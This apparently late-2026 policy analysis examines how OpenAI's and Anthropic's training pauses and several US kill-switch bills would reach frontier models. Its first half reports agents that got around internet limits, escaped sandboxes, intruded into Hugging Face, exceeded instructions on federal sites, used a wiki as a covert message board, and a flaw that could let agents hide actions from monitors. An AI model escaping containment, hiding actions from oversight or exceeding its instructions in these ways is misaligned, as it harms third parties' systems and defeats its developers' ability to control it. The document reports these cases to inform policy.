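OpenAI placed separate restrictions on Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities. It then required its strictest security for any work involving Astra. Some training and evaluation already met that standard, but as of 18 August OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to safer environments. It moved safety and alignment research first.

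The company had also once paused internal deployment while it built new safeguards, a step that Zvi Mowshowitz praised in his newsletter, thezvi. Unlike a pause in training, this kind of pause covers a model that staff already use in their work.

### The September pause

On 20 September, during a training run, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Since the summer, OpenAI had expected staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether this alert was top-priority.

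On 25 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause than the one in August, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models". Unlike the August pause, this one applied whether or not the company meant to release a model, so it would have covered a successor to IM1 if it was capable enough. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved in the events of 20 September.

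News outlets read the sentence differently. Business Standard took it to cover all training and evaluation, plus any use of the models with tools. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, took "with tool-use" to apply to training as well, so that the pause covered only training with tools. Under that reading, OpenAI could have continued pretraining its next model, since pretraining needs no tools. Exame also reports that OpenAI did not say which other models were covered or whether "tool-use" meant only tools that reach the internet.

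The September sentence also did not exclude customers. A customer who asks a chatbot to search the web is running inference with tool use, so the literal wording would have cut that person off if the chatbot ran on one of the most capable models. OpenAI later said it resumed "internal inference" when the pause ended, which makes it fairly clear that the company did not mean to include customers, but the September sentence lacked the word "internal".

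Accounts differ on what triggered the pause. OpenAI's report attributed it to the events of 20 September. The Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, connected it with a different disclosure made hours earlier, that OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer had exceeded their instructions. In one case they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Fixing the network controls is a sensible condition for restarting if a hole in them triggered the pause, but it would not correct the agents' habit of exceeding instructions if that was the trigger.

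OpenAI had said it would end the pause only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing further red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. It resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. It decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work covered by that pause was idle for less than 11 days.

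For the red-teaming, OpenAI set teams of agents, built on what it described as its strongest models, to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off computers for running untrusted code) and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training. Its broadest pause therefore had a large exception in practice, because the company could not meet its own condition for restarting without running very capable models with tools.

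### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic defined its pauses by task more than by model. In late July, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own. It then stopped external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and briefly stopped its internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published its account. Outside testers who work with reduced safeguards must now isolate the test from the internet by default, write the test's limits into the prompt, and run a monitor that can end the test.

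Anthropic also paused "higher-risk" RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the rules for grading the result. A developer can switch off one environment and continue training the same model on others, so the pause was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had "paused training of unreleased models", while Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) more accurately described a pause in "some" training.

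During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Most RL training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until someone could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

Because the pause covered "pre-release" models, it missed some of the systems most like those in the incidents. Mythos 5, the model in the British institute's test, had gone to selected partners in June without the usual cyber safeguards. The pause did not apply to those partners, and Anthropic said it was still developing rules for them. The new rules for testers also do not apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5, which seems reasonable given those safeguards.

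Anthropic let its staff keep using unreleased models in their ordinary work. In this respect its measures were narrower than OpenAI's September pause, which covered internal inference. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use by agents and began building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Who decides which models are "most capable"

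In each case the company decided the scope. Between July and September OpenAI referred to "frontier" models, "latest models intended for deployment", models "of Sol capability or higher", Astra, and its "most capable models". Only the terms that name Sol or Astra give an outsider any point of comparison.

The Sol rule determines which models OpenAI must monitor, and it is probably the most useful of these definitions. It compares a model with a product that outsiders can test, it covers internal models as well as public ones, and OpenAI does not have to rewrite it each time it builds a stronger model. But somebody must still decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol, and only OpenAI can test a model it hasn't released. OpenAI also has not said which abilities count, and a model may match Sol at hacking but fall well short of it at everything else.

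Of the two terms in Anthropic's definition, "pre-release" is easier to apply, because a model either has been released or has not. Anthropic itself judges which of its training tasks are "higher-risk". In an earlier review, it found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training too long. A pause that depends on the same kind of review can miss environments in the same way.

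Better tests would help, but perhaps not enough. In September Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. A promise to pause whenever such a check failed would therefore not have triggered a pause before these incidents.

### Whether narrow pauses are enough

The June order cut off all Fable 5 users for eighteen days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses halted work much closer to the source of the danger and did little to customers except delay new models. A company can also write a much more precise order than an official can. No regulator knew in July that OpenAI had a model called IM1, or which of its research clusters could execute code.

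Some safety research also requires running dangerous models. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat or already had. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A ban on all training would have prevented this experiment, which gave useful evidence about how such behaviour arises.

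However, exempting safety research based on its purpose is risky, since the July evaluation was also meant to serve safety. OpenAI took a better approach in August by letting safety research return first, but only in the more secure environments, so the exemption depended on how well it had contained the models. Anthropic's experiment was safer for a similar reason: another AI model simulated the results of every action, so nothing reached a real system.

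The more serious objection is that outsiders cannot check any of this. Gina Neff, director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reports. Mowshowitz welcomed the announcement but said the details and follow-through would matter.

Outsiders have found it hard to tell whether the pauses were in force. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to think that the pause was still in force. Anthropic revealed its pauses only after most of the work had resumed. Disclosure of the incidents has also been incomplete. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers found 15,000 edits on a German wiki that OpenAI agents had used as a message board. The edits dated from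 May, and OpenAI already knew about them but had declined to disclose them.

Two outside safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident independently. In a separate pilot review, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

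Outsiders could check a total halt somewhat more easily than a narrow pause, since a developer that stopped all its training would leave a great many chips idle. They can't tell whether a company has switched off a tenth of its training environments. A company that wants credit for a narrow pause should therefore publish more about it than OpenAI and Anthropic did. It should at least list the models covered (by code name if necessary), the workloads, the exceptions, and the dates the pause began and ended. An outside evaluator could then compare the list with the company's records of what ran.

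Anthropic seems to accept part of this. It distinguishes pacing within one company from pacing across the industry, and argues that the industry-wide kind should be "legible and verifiable". It did not hold its own pauses to that standard. Arguably it should have, because commercial pressure is most likely to distort the decision to restart. Sydney von Arx, founder of the safety organisation Nightingale, asked in Exame whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and resume as quickly as possible. The number of flaws OpenAI's red-teaming found suggests it was more than a quick fix, but it tested whether agents could get out, not why they kept trying.

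### Results for the eight test systems

OpenAI now also organises its controls by where a model runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. The pauses mostly affected research and deliberately left customers' systems running, so "missed" in the first two rows of the table is a fault only if the danger comes from customers' use.

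| Test system | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flagship sold as hosted access | Missed, on purpose | Apparently missed, though the wording could cover tool use | Missed, on purpose |
| 2. The same model on a cloud service | Missed | Apparently missed | Missed |
| 3. Stronger unreleased internal model | Partly reached: IM1 quarantined, tool use in research clusters stopped | Reached when it used tools, if among the "most capable" | Missed for ordinary staff use, which got more monitoring |
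| 4. Model still in training | Partly reached: RL on future products and the largest run | Reached, though perhaps only for training with tools | Partly reached: higher-risk environments only |
| 5. Model under test on outside systems | Reached, but only after the intrusion | Reached, except for red-teaming | Reached if pre-release; Mythos 5 had already gone to partners |
| 6. Customer's derivative | Missed | Missed | Missed |
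| 7. Open-weight copies | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 8. Older or rival model | Missed: each company bound only itself | Missed, including OpenAI's own less capable models | Missed |

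## The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the government decide what the largest developers must stop, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic made for themselves in the summer of 2026. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

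The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in its draft of 13 July, would require certain companies to keep a technical means of stopping their models. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The draft calls each such model "covered technology" and each such company a "covered entity". A company that defied an order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

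### What $100 million of computing buys

An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The bill sets no threshold in number of operations, so which models it covers depends on the price of renting chips.

Suppose an hour on an H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, costs $2. For $100 million a developer then gets 50 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. The threshold is then

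5 × 10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations.

This is about seven times the European Union's threshold and a little below the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok-3, from 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. At $2 an hour, GPT-4 would have cost about $28 million and Grok-3 about $640 million, so the bill would cover Grok-3 but not GPT-4. The price would have to rise above $7 for the bill to cover GPT-4, or fall to about 31 cents for it to miss Grok-3. For a model between the two, the choice of price could determine whether the bill applies, since halving the price doubles the threshold.

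The secretary determines the price, but the bill does not specify which chip, rental length or date to use. Cloud companies charge less per hour on long contracts. If the secretary uses current prices, a model can drop out of the definition as chips get cheaper, even though it is just as dangerous. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided this by using prices at the start of training.

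Even with a fixed date for each model, a dollar limit loosens over time. Cheaper chips let a developer buy more operations for $100 million, and better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. Both trends move capable new models out of coverage unless somebody lowers the limit.

However, the word "developed" may bring more systems under the Act, because it is broader than "trained". It could include the computing used for failed runs, experiments and an earlier model. On that reading, a customer who spends $50,000 adapting a flagship model would also have a covered system, because the flagship's computing went into developing it. This argument is harder to make for a separate model that the customer has trained on the flagship's answers.

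### Revenue from a model launched this year

To be a covered entity, a company must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, and must make "such technology" available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have had at least $500 million in combined gross revenue "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year.

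In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads the bill as aimed at frontier developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. Under that reading, the bill would not cover an ordinary business that buys software with ChatGPT built in. She expects few companies to reach $500 million.

The bill leaves open whether "such technology" means one model or all the company's covered models together, and news reports describe it both ways. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* refers to revenue "from a model", while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, citing the Wall Street Journal, refers to revenue "from those systems".

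Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. On the single-model reading, which counts only that model's sales in the previous year, Anthropic would not have been a covered entity for Fable 5 at any time in 2026, even if the bill had already been law and however much the model earned that year. Coverage would start in January 2027, and only if the model's sales between June and December 2026 had reached $500 million.

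A launch late in the year creates an even longer gap. A model that goes on sale on 1 December and earns $400 million a month finishes the year below the limit, so it stays outside the law for the whole of the next year. By the end of that year it has earned $5.2 billion, and its developer may well have replaced it.

Under the company-wide reading, the Act covers Fable 5 from its first day if Anthropic's earlier models brought in $500 million in 2025 and were expensive enough to count as covered technology. A developer's first large model would still not be covered for a while, nor would a laboratory that builds very capable models but sells nothing.

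The same two words also determine whether the bill reaches internal deployment. The definition of covered technology does not require release or sale. A company covered because of its products would have to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and on the company-wide reading this appears to include a model it has never offered to anyone. On the single-model reading, a company is not a covered entity for a model it keeps to itself, because that model has no outside users and no revenue.

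The grammar slightly favours the single-model reading, since "such technology" follows "a covered technology". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also takes the revenue to be what an operator earned "from it". But the Dictionary Act, which sets default rules for reading federal statutes, supports the company-wide reading, because it treats a singular word as including the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. The bill's purpose also supports that reading, because on the single-model reading the bill would not have covered Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or OpenAI's internal model IM1 in July 2026, the models behind the two episodes that the sponsors cite. The sponsors therefore probably intended the company-wide reading, but they could remove the doubt by writing "from all covered technologies".

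### What the yearly rule can and cannot change

A company is exempt if it operates or offers a covered technology for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". At present this exemption has little effect, because a company with $500 million in revenue from AI is almost certainly operating commercially. The word "only" also prevents a large developer from exempting itself by running a research project alongside its paid service.

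The exemption would matter more if the revenue limit were lowered. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after, the secretary would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule. The secretary could set the revenue limit at zero but could not remove the exemption. A university that trained a $100 million model for its own research would still be exempt, even if the model was as capable as a commercial one.

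The power to redefine is otherwise very wide. The secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, whether a company's work could advance cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and how a developer makes its weights available, but no provision limits how far the definitions may move. A rule could replace the dollar limit with a number of operations, count revenue across models and expressly include internal models. An administration that disliked the law could also raise both limits until the law covered nobody. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece against the bill, argues that CISA would have far too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. The second objection is a reason to allow some discretion, since Congress is unlikely to rewrite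 a poor measure every year.

The definition of an incident is harder to fix. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also determine which security incidents the law covers. But the draft provides for yearly updates to only two terms, and "covered incident" is not one of them, so Congress would have to correct any mistake in the definition.

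### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion would count

The secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a covered model down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
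- Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without authorisation and gaining access to its own weights.

None of them counts unless it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in an evaluation of OpenAI's models, and CyberScoop concludes that the bill excludes the scenarios that prompted it. Lieu's own article, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), adds that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models exploited outside systems "during testing". The exclusion might therefore apply to many of the summer's incidents.

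One reply is that the conduct of OpenAI's agents no longer counted as red-teaming under the bill's definition once they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, simulate real conditions and use adversarial methods to find flaws, and by then the agents had left the controlled environment.

The bill does not define "other structured testing". It treats red-teaming as one kind of structured testing and requires a controlled environment only for that kind, which suggests that other tests do not need one. OpenAI could argue that an evaluation with 898 set tasks is structured testing wherever the agents end up. The government could answer that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test, and that Congress surely wanted to protect evaluators who provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory, not break-ins at other companies.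 Both arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI's seems stronger on the wording alone.

If the secretary decided that the intrusion counted, OpenAI would have to comply with the order even if it petitioned for reconsideration, which it could do within 48 hours. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as refused. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

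The doubt helps the company earlier, when it decides whether to report an incident. Covered entities must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and each company makes the first judgement about whether one has happened. A company that sincerely believes the testing exclusion applies has nothing to report. The victim may not report anything either if it has not noticed the intrusion, as was the case for two victims in Anthropic's incidents.

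Even without the exclusion, the intrusion fits the definition poorly. It caused no deaths and apparently far less than $100 million in damage, so the government would have to rely on concealment or loss of control. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". Lieu similarly writes that the model "was just trying to finish its homework". If so, OpenAI had set the goal, and only the method was unintended. The government's best argument is that the definition's examples include altering a safety restriction without authorisation, and agents that get round a limit on internet access have come close to doing that.

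Drafters could settle most of this by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the controlled environment. Evaluators could still provoke a model into attacking a simulated hospital without triggering a shutdown order, but an attack on a real hospital would count as an incident even if it began as a test.

The June episode fits the trigger even less well. The jailbroken Fable 5 had done what Amazon's researchers asked, and nobody had reported a death or large losses. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, nevertheless claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both episodes. In it, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a power to act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk" of catastrophe. But the draft mentions credible risk only in the part about what companies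 must be technically able to do. The secretary can give orders only after an incident, so officials who feared a repeat of the Fable 5 episode would probably have to use export law again.

### What an order may demand

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may include any of the actions that a covered company has to be capable of:

- stopping inference;
- ending users' access;
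- suspending an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the secretary considers risky;
- shutting the model down.

The phrase "may include" appears to also allow milder steps, such as slowing the model. The company must also preserve the weights and the records of what the model did, so it cannot comply by deleting the model.

Suspending a use pattern is the most useful option for avoiding an order that stops too much. In June the Commerce Department could have targeted only requests like those in Amazon's report, whoever sent them. Anthropic later did roughly that with a new classifier. But the bill lets the secretary target use patterns that risk breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and those terms forbid many things that are far from catastrophic. Users who do those things would be protected mainly by the proportionality requirement.

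**Training.** The bill does not define "shut down". It lists stopping inference and ending access separately, so shutting down presumably means something more, possibly halting further training. Lieu's public account suggests that the power does not cover training. He told CNBC in an interview that his office republished, "We don't slow down how they build their models" (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), and he described the power as applying after a company completes its model. The draft's heading also suggests a focus on deployment, since it refers to "deployment corrections".

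An order to stop all inference would also halt the reinforcement learning part of training, because each attempt at a task is inference. It would not halt pretraining, which does not rely on inference. A half-trained successor may also not yet count as a system that somebody has "developed", so the bill probably does not cover it.

A competing bill is clearer on this point. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Development would ordinarily include training, and the secretary could act before an accident happened.

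**Cloud hosts.** A cloud company that serves somebody else's model operates a covered technology and offers it to third parties. If it also earns $500 million from doing so, it is a covered entity, and the secretary can send it an order directly instead of relying on the developer, as the Commerce Department did in June. But an order goes to "the covered entity at issue", so if the incident happened on the developer's own servers, a cloud company running identical weights could argue that it was not at issue. A smaller host would fall outside the definition, and the government would again depend on the developer's contract with it.

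An order to stop inference on the developer's or cloud company's machines also stops the versions of the model that customers have adapted there. The Act would cover a customer's own model trained on the flagship model's answers only if that model's own computing cost over $100 million and its owner had $500 million in revenue. Very few such models would meet both tests.

### Services that depend on the model

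A water company might use an agent built on a flagship model to schedule its pumps. If the government shut the model down after an incident elsewhere, the company would lose its scheduler. CyberScoop expects agents to become part of banking, e-commerce, power grids and water systems, and warns that mandatory kill switches would build a point of failure into all of them.

Under the bill, the secretary must consider a set of graduated measures when writing the rule on what companies must be able to do. These include moving a dependent operation to a backup system or to an earlier version of the model. The secretary must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

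These are duties to consider, and neither is a condition of an emergency order. The order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not mention the harm the shutdown itself may cause. The company must notify operators and users as soon as practicable, but only after it receives the order, so users may get no warning before a shutdown. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that British customers got none when they lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

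Switching to an earlier model is technically feasible, since Opus 4.8 already answers the requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks. The switch would be harder for the water company, because an older model may handle the same instructions worse and may share the flaw that led to the shutdown. The older model would also need enough chips to take on the flagship's users at once. The developer can redirect requests, but only the water company can keep staff who know how to schedule pumps by hand, and the bill imposes no duty on the company.

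Exempting infrastructure altogether would be worse, because an agent misbehaving inside a power grid is one of the best reasons to have a shutdown power. The definition of loss of control also explicitly mentions critical infrastructure. A planned transfer to a fallback is better. The secretary could strengthen this approach by requiring developers to test the transfer in advance and by giving dependent users a few hours' notice unless the danger is immediate. Customers can do part of this themselves. Bhargava reports that some already ask vendors for contract terms that let them stop a misbehaving system, and they could also ask for a tested fallback.

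### The sponsors' case and the critics

Lieu argues that the June order proved the need for a law, because Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that offered "no graduated options" and "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". He compares the bill with the government's powers to recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. His office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

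The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made a similar complaint in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, before the bill existed. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. The bill supplies a framework, with a named official, a list of triggers, a report to Congress and court review. The June letter had few of these.

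The failure of the automatic stop in OpenAI's September training run also supports the shutdown requirement. Even one of the world's best-funded developers can have a switch that fails, so a duty to maintain one has a practical purpose, although this bill might not apply to a training run.

The draft gives less support to the claim that the response is "graduated by design". Lieu describes a rule of restricting first and shutting down "only when nothing less will do". The draft requires proportionality and lists milder measures for the secretary to consider, but it does not require anyone to try one first.

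In October, Klaassen and Frazier complained in Lawfare that lawmakers' proposals leave unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Their objection about who decides has little force against this bill. It is clear that an order would be justified after ten deaths, but unclear whether one would be justified after a test escapes. Their objection about what would be shut off is the strongest, because the meanings of "such technology" and "shut down" are uncertain.

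One of Thierer's objections in Reason is that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He is right about the intrusion itself, since nobody knew for nine days whose agents were in Hugging Face's systems. But an order could still govern what happened next, such as when OpenAI would be allowed to run the same models with tools again.

He also fears that companies would treat the legal requirement as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. That can happen with any minimum standard. The objection is stronger where companies already do more than the law would require, and the evidence from September is mixed on whether they do so for shutting down training runs.

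Thierer adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. The bill does not exempt foreign companies, and one that sold hosted access to Americans might meet the definition, though enforcing an order abroad would be harder. But the disadvantage seems small, because maintaining the ability to switch off a hosted service costs a developer little compared with training. Foreign customers' trust is a more serious concern. CyberScoop asks which foreign government will want American agents that Washington can switch off, although after June foreign governments had reason to worry about that even without the bill.

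Thierer warns that officials could abuse a switch over a technology that carries speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears. The court review and the list of incidents partly address Thierer's concern. It still applies to the reference to terms of service, which Congress could delete without weakening the power to deal with catastrophes.

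CyberScoop compares the kill switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found a serious flaw. The comparison is loose, as CyberScoop partly concedes. A company that hosts a model can already turn it off, and Anthropic did so within hours in June. The bill would add a new weakness only if the rules required some form of remote control that outsiders could reach, and the draft gives the government no direct access to the machines.

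### Prospects in Congress

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. After that, a member would have to reintroduce it. Lieu's position has improved because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November, and they will control the next House.

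Control of Congress may not be enough to pass the act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. A delay would give the sponsors time to rewrite the revenue clause and the testing exclusion.

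### Results for the eight test systems

The table assumes that the bill is law with its July definitions, the developer is large, its flagship model is new this year, and the system in question has just caused serious harm.

| Test system | Single-model reading | Company-wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flagship sold as hosted access | Missed until at least the next calendar year | Reached |
| 2. The same model on a cloud service | Missed for the same period | Reached directly if the host earns $500 million from covered models; otherwise through the developer |
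| 3. Stronger unreleased internal model | Missed: no outside users and no revenue | Apparently reached, if its computing cost over $100 million |
| 4. Model still in training | Missed | Pretraining probably missed; an order to stop inference might halt reinforcement learning |
| 5. Model under test on outside systems | Missed if unreleased or new | Probably missed, because of the exclusion for structured testing |
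| 6. Customer's derivative | Missed while the flagship is | Reached on the developer's machines; a separate distilled model is almost always missed |
| 7. Open-weight copies | Missed | Missed: Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models |
| 8. Older or rival model | Reached if it earned $500 million last year | Reached if its provider qualifies |

The last row changes if only the flagship has caused harm. In that case, the secretary could not order a rival to stop a model with the same abilities, because the rival had no incident of its own.

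## The AI Emergency Button Act and the Sanders–Casar pause bill

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the government act after an incident. Two other bills from September 2026 don't require an incident. The AI Emergency Button Act, from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, applies when a company sells an advanced model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, applies mainly while a developer is still building one. Both bills can miss a finished model that a company uses only in-house, because it is no longer in development and hasn't been sold.

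### A switch as a condition of sale

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He said a company that wants to "sell an advanced AI model in the United States of America" must give the model a kill switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Press coverage of the two bills does not include their definition of "advanced", and the legal wording may be broader or narrower than Kennedy's remark.

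If the bill works as he described it, it requires no switch for a model that nobody sells. That leaves out models that are in training, under test or used only by the developer's staff. OpenAI would not have needed a switch for its research model IM1. A company could also sell what such a model produces, such as software or drug designs, without selling the model.

Offering a model for free only sometimes exempts it from the switch requirement. If a chatbot's free and paid versions run on the same model, the company still sells that model, and a switch that stops it would stop it for free users too. A developer that only publishes weights for anyone to download sells nothing, so it appears to fall outside the requirement. If the developer also sells hosted access to the same model, the requirement is hard to interpret, because the developer can install a switch on its own servers but not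 on other people's copies. It could mean that the switch need only work on the seller's machines, or that no company could lawfully sell a model in the United States once its weights were public.

The bill also seems to exclude models sold only abroad, even if they run on American servers. This is a serious gap for agents, because an agent sold in Germany can break into a network in Ohio.

The bill is also poorly suited to Kennedy's own worst case. He warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable versions of themselves, could take a model beyond effective human control. Most of that work would happen inside a company's laboratory, on models it had not yet put on sale.

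### Leaving the switch with the company

Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using the switch. The bill therefore creates a shutdown requirement but doesn't give the government the power to order a shutdown. If it had been the only law available in June, Anthropic, which disagreed with officials about the danger, could have kept Fable 5 running.

This protects against officials misusing the power, one of Adam Thierer's fears about the AI Kill Switch Act. But it means a model stops only if its developer notices the problem and wants to stop it, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

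The duty would probably change little for a hosted flagship model, since the provider can already switch it off. It would be more useful for training runs like OpenAI's on 20 September, but a training run is not a sale, so the duty would not cover it. A company might use the same switch for its products and its internal systems, but it would not be required to.

The word "sell" also leaves open who has to build the switch. Many software companies sell products that run on another company's model. If only the model's developer counts as its seller, these companies would have no new duty. If they count as sellers too, the duty could reach many firms that are not ready for it. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

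### Rand Paul's objection

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked Kennedy's request. He warned that an open-ended duty could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical applications, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. His reply did not address Paul's complaint about breadth.

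Whether Paul is right depends on how the bill defines "advanced". A numerical threshold would exclude most of the software he mentioned. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill of September 2025, counts a system as advanced if its training used more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A medical software firm that trained its own prescription checker on 100 H100 chips for a month, at 40 per cent of their capacity, would use about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of that limit. The AI Kill Switch Act's limits on computing cost and revenue would also exclude the firm.

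If a prescription checker sends each question to a flagship model above the limit, someone would need to be able to switch that model off, but the limit alone doesn't settle who. The sensible reading is that this duty falls on the flagship's developer. A doctor using the checker would not have to build anything, but would lose the checker if the developer switched off the model.

Paul has a better case on search engines. A search company may well use one of its largest models to write the answers above its links, and that model could count as advanced under any reasonable definition. But the duty would apply to the model, so the company could turn off the written answers and keep showing links.

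His objection is therefore a good reason to put a threshold and a definition of "seller" in the bill, and it would be fair criticism of a definition that consisted only of the word "advanced." It is a weaker reason to have no bill, because other members of Congress have already drafted thresholds that exclude ordinary medical software.

### What Sanders and Casar would stop

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It combines several controls with different scopes:

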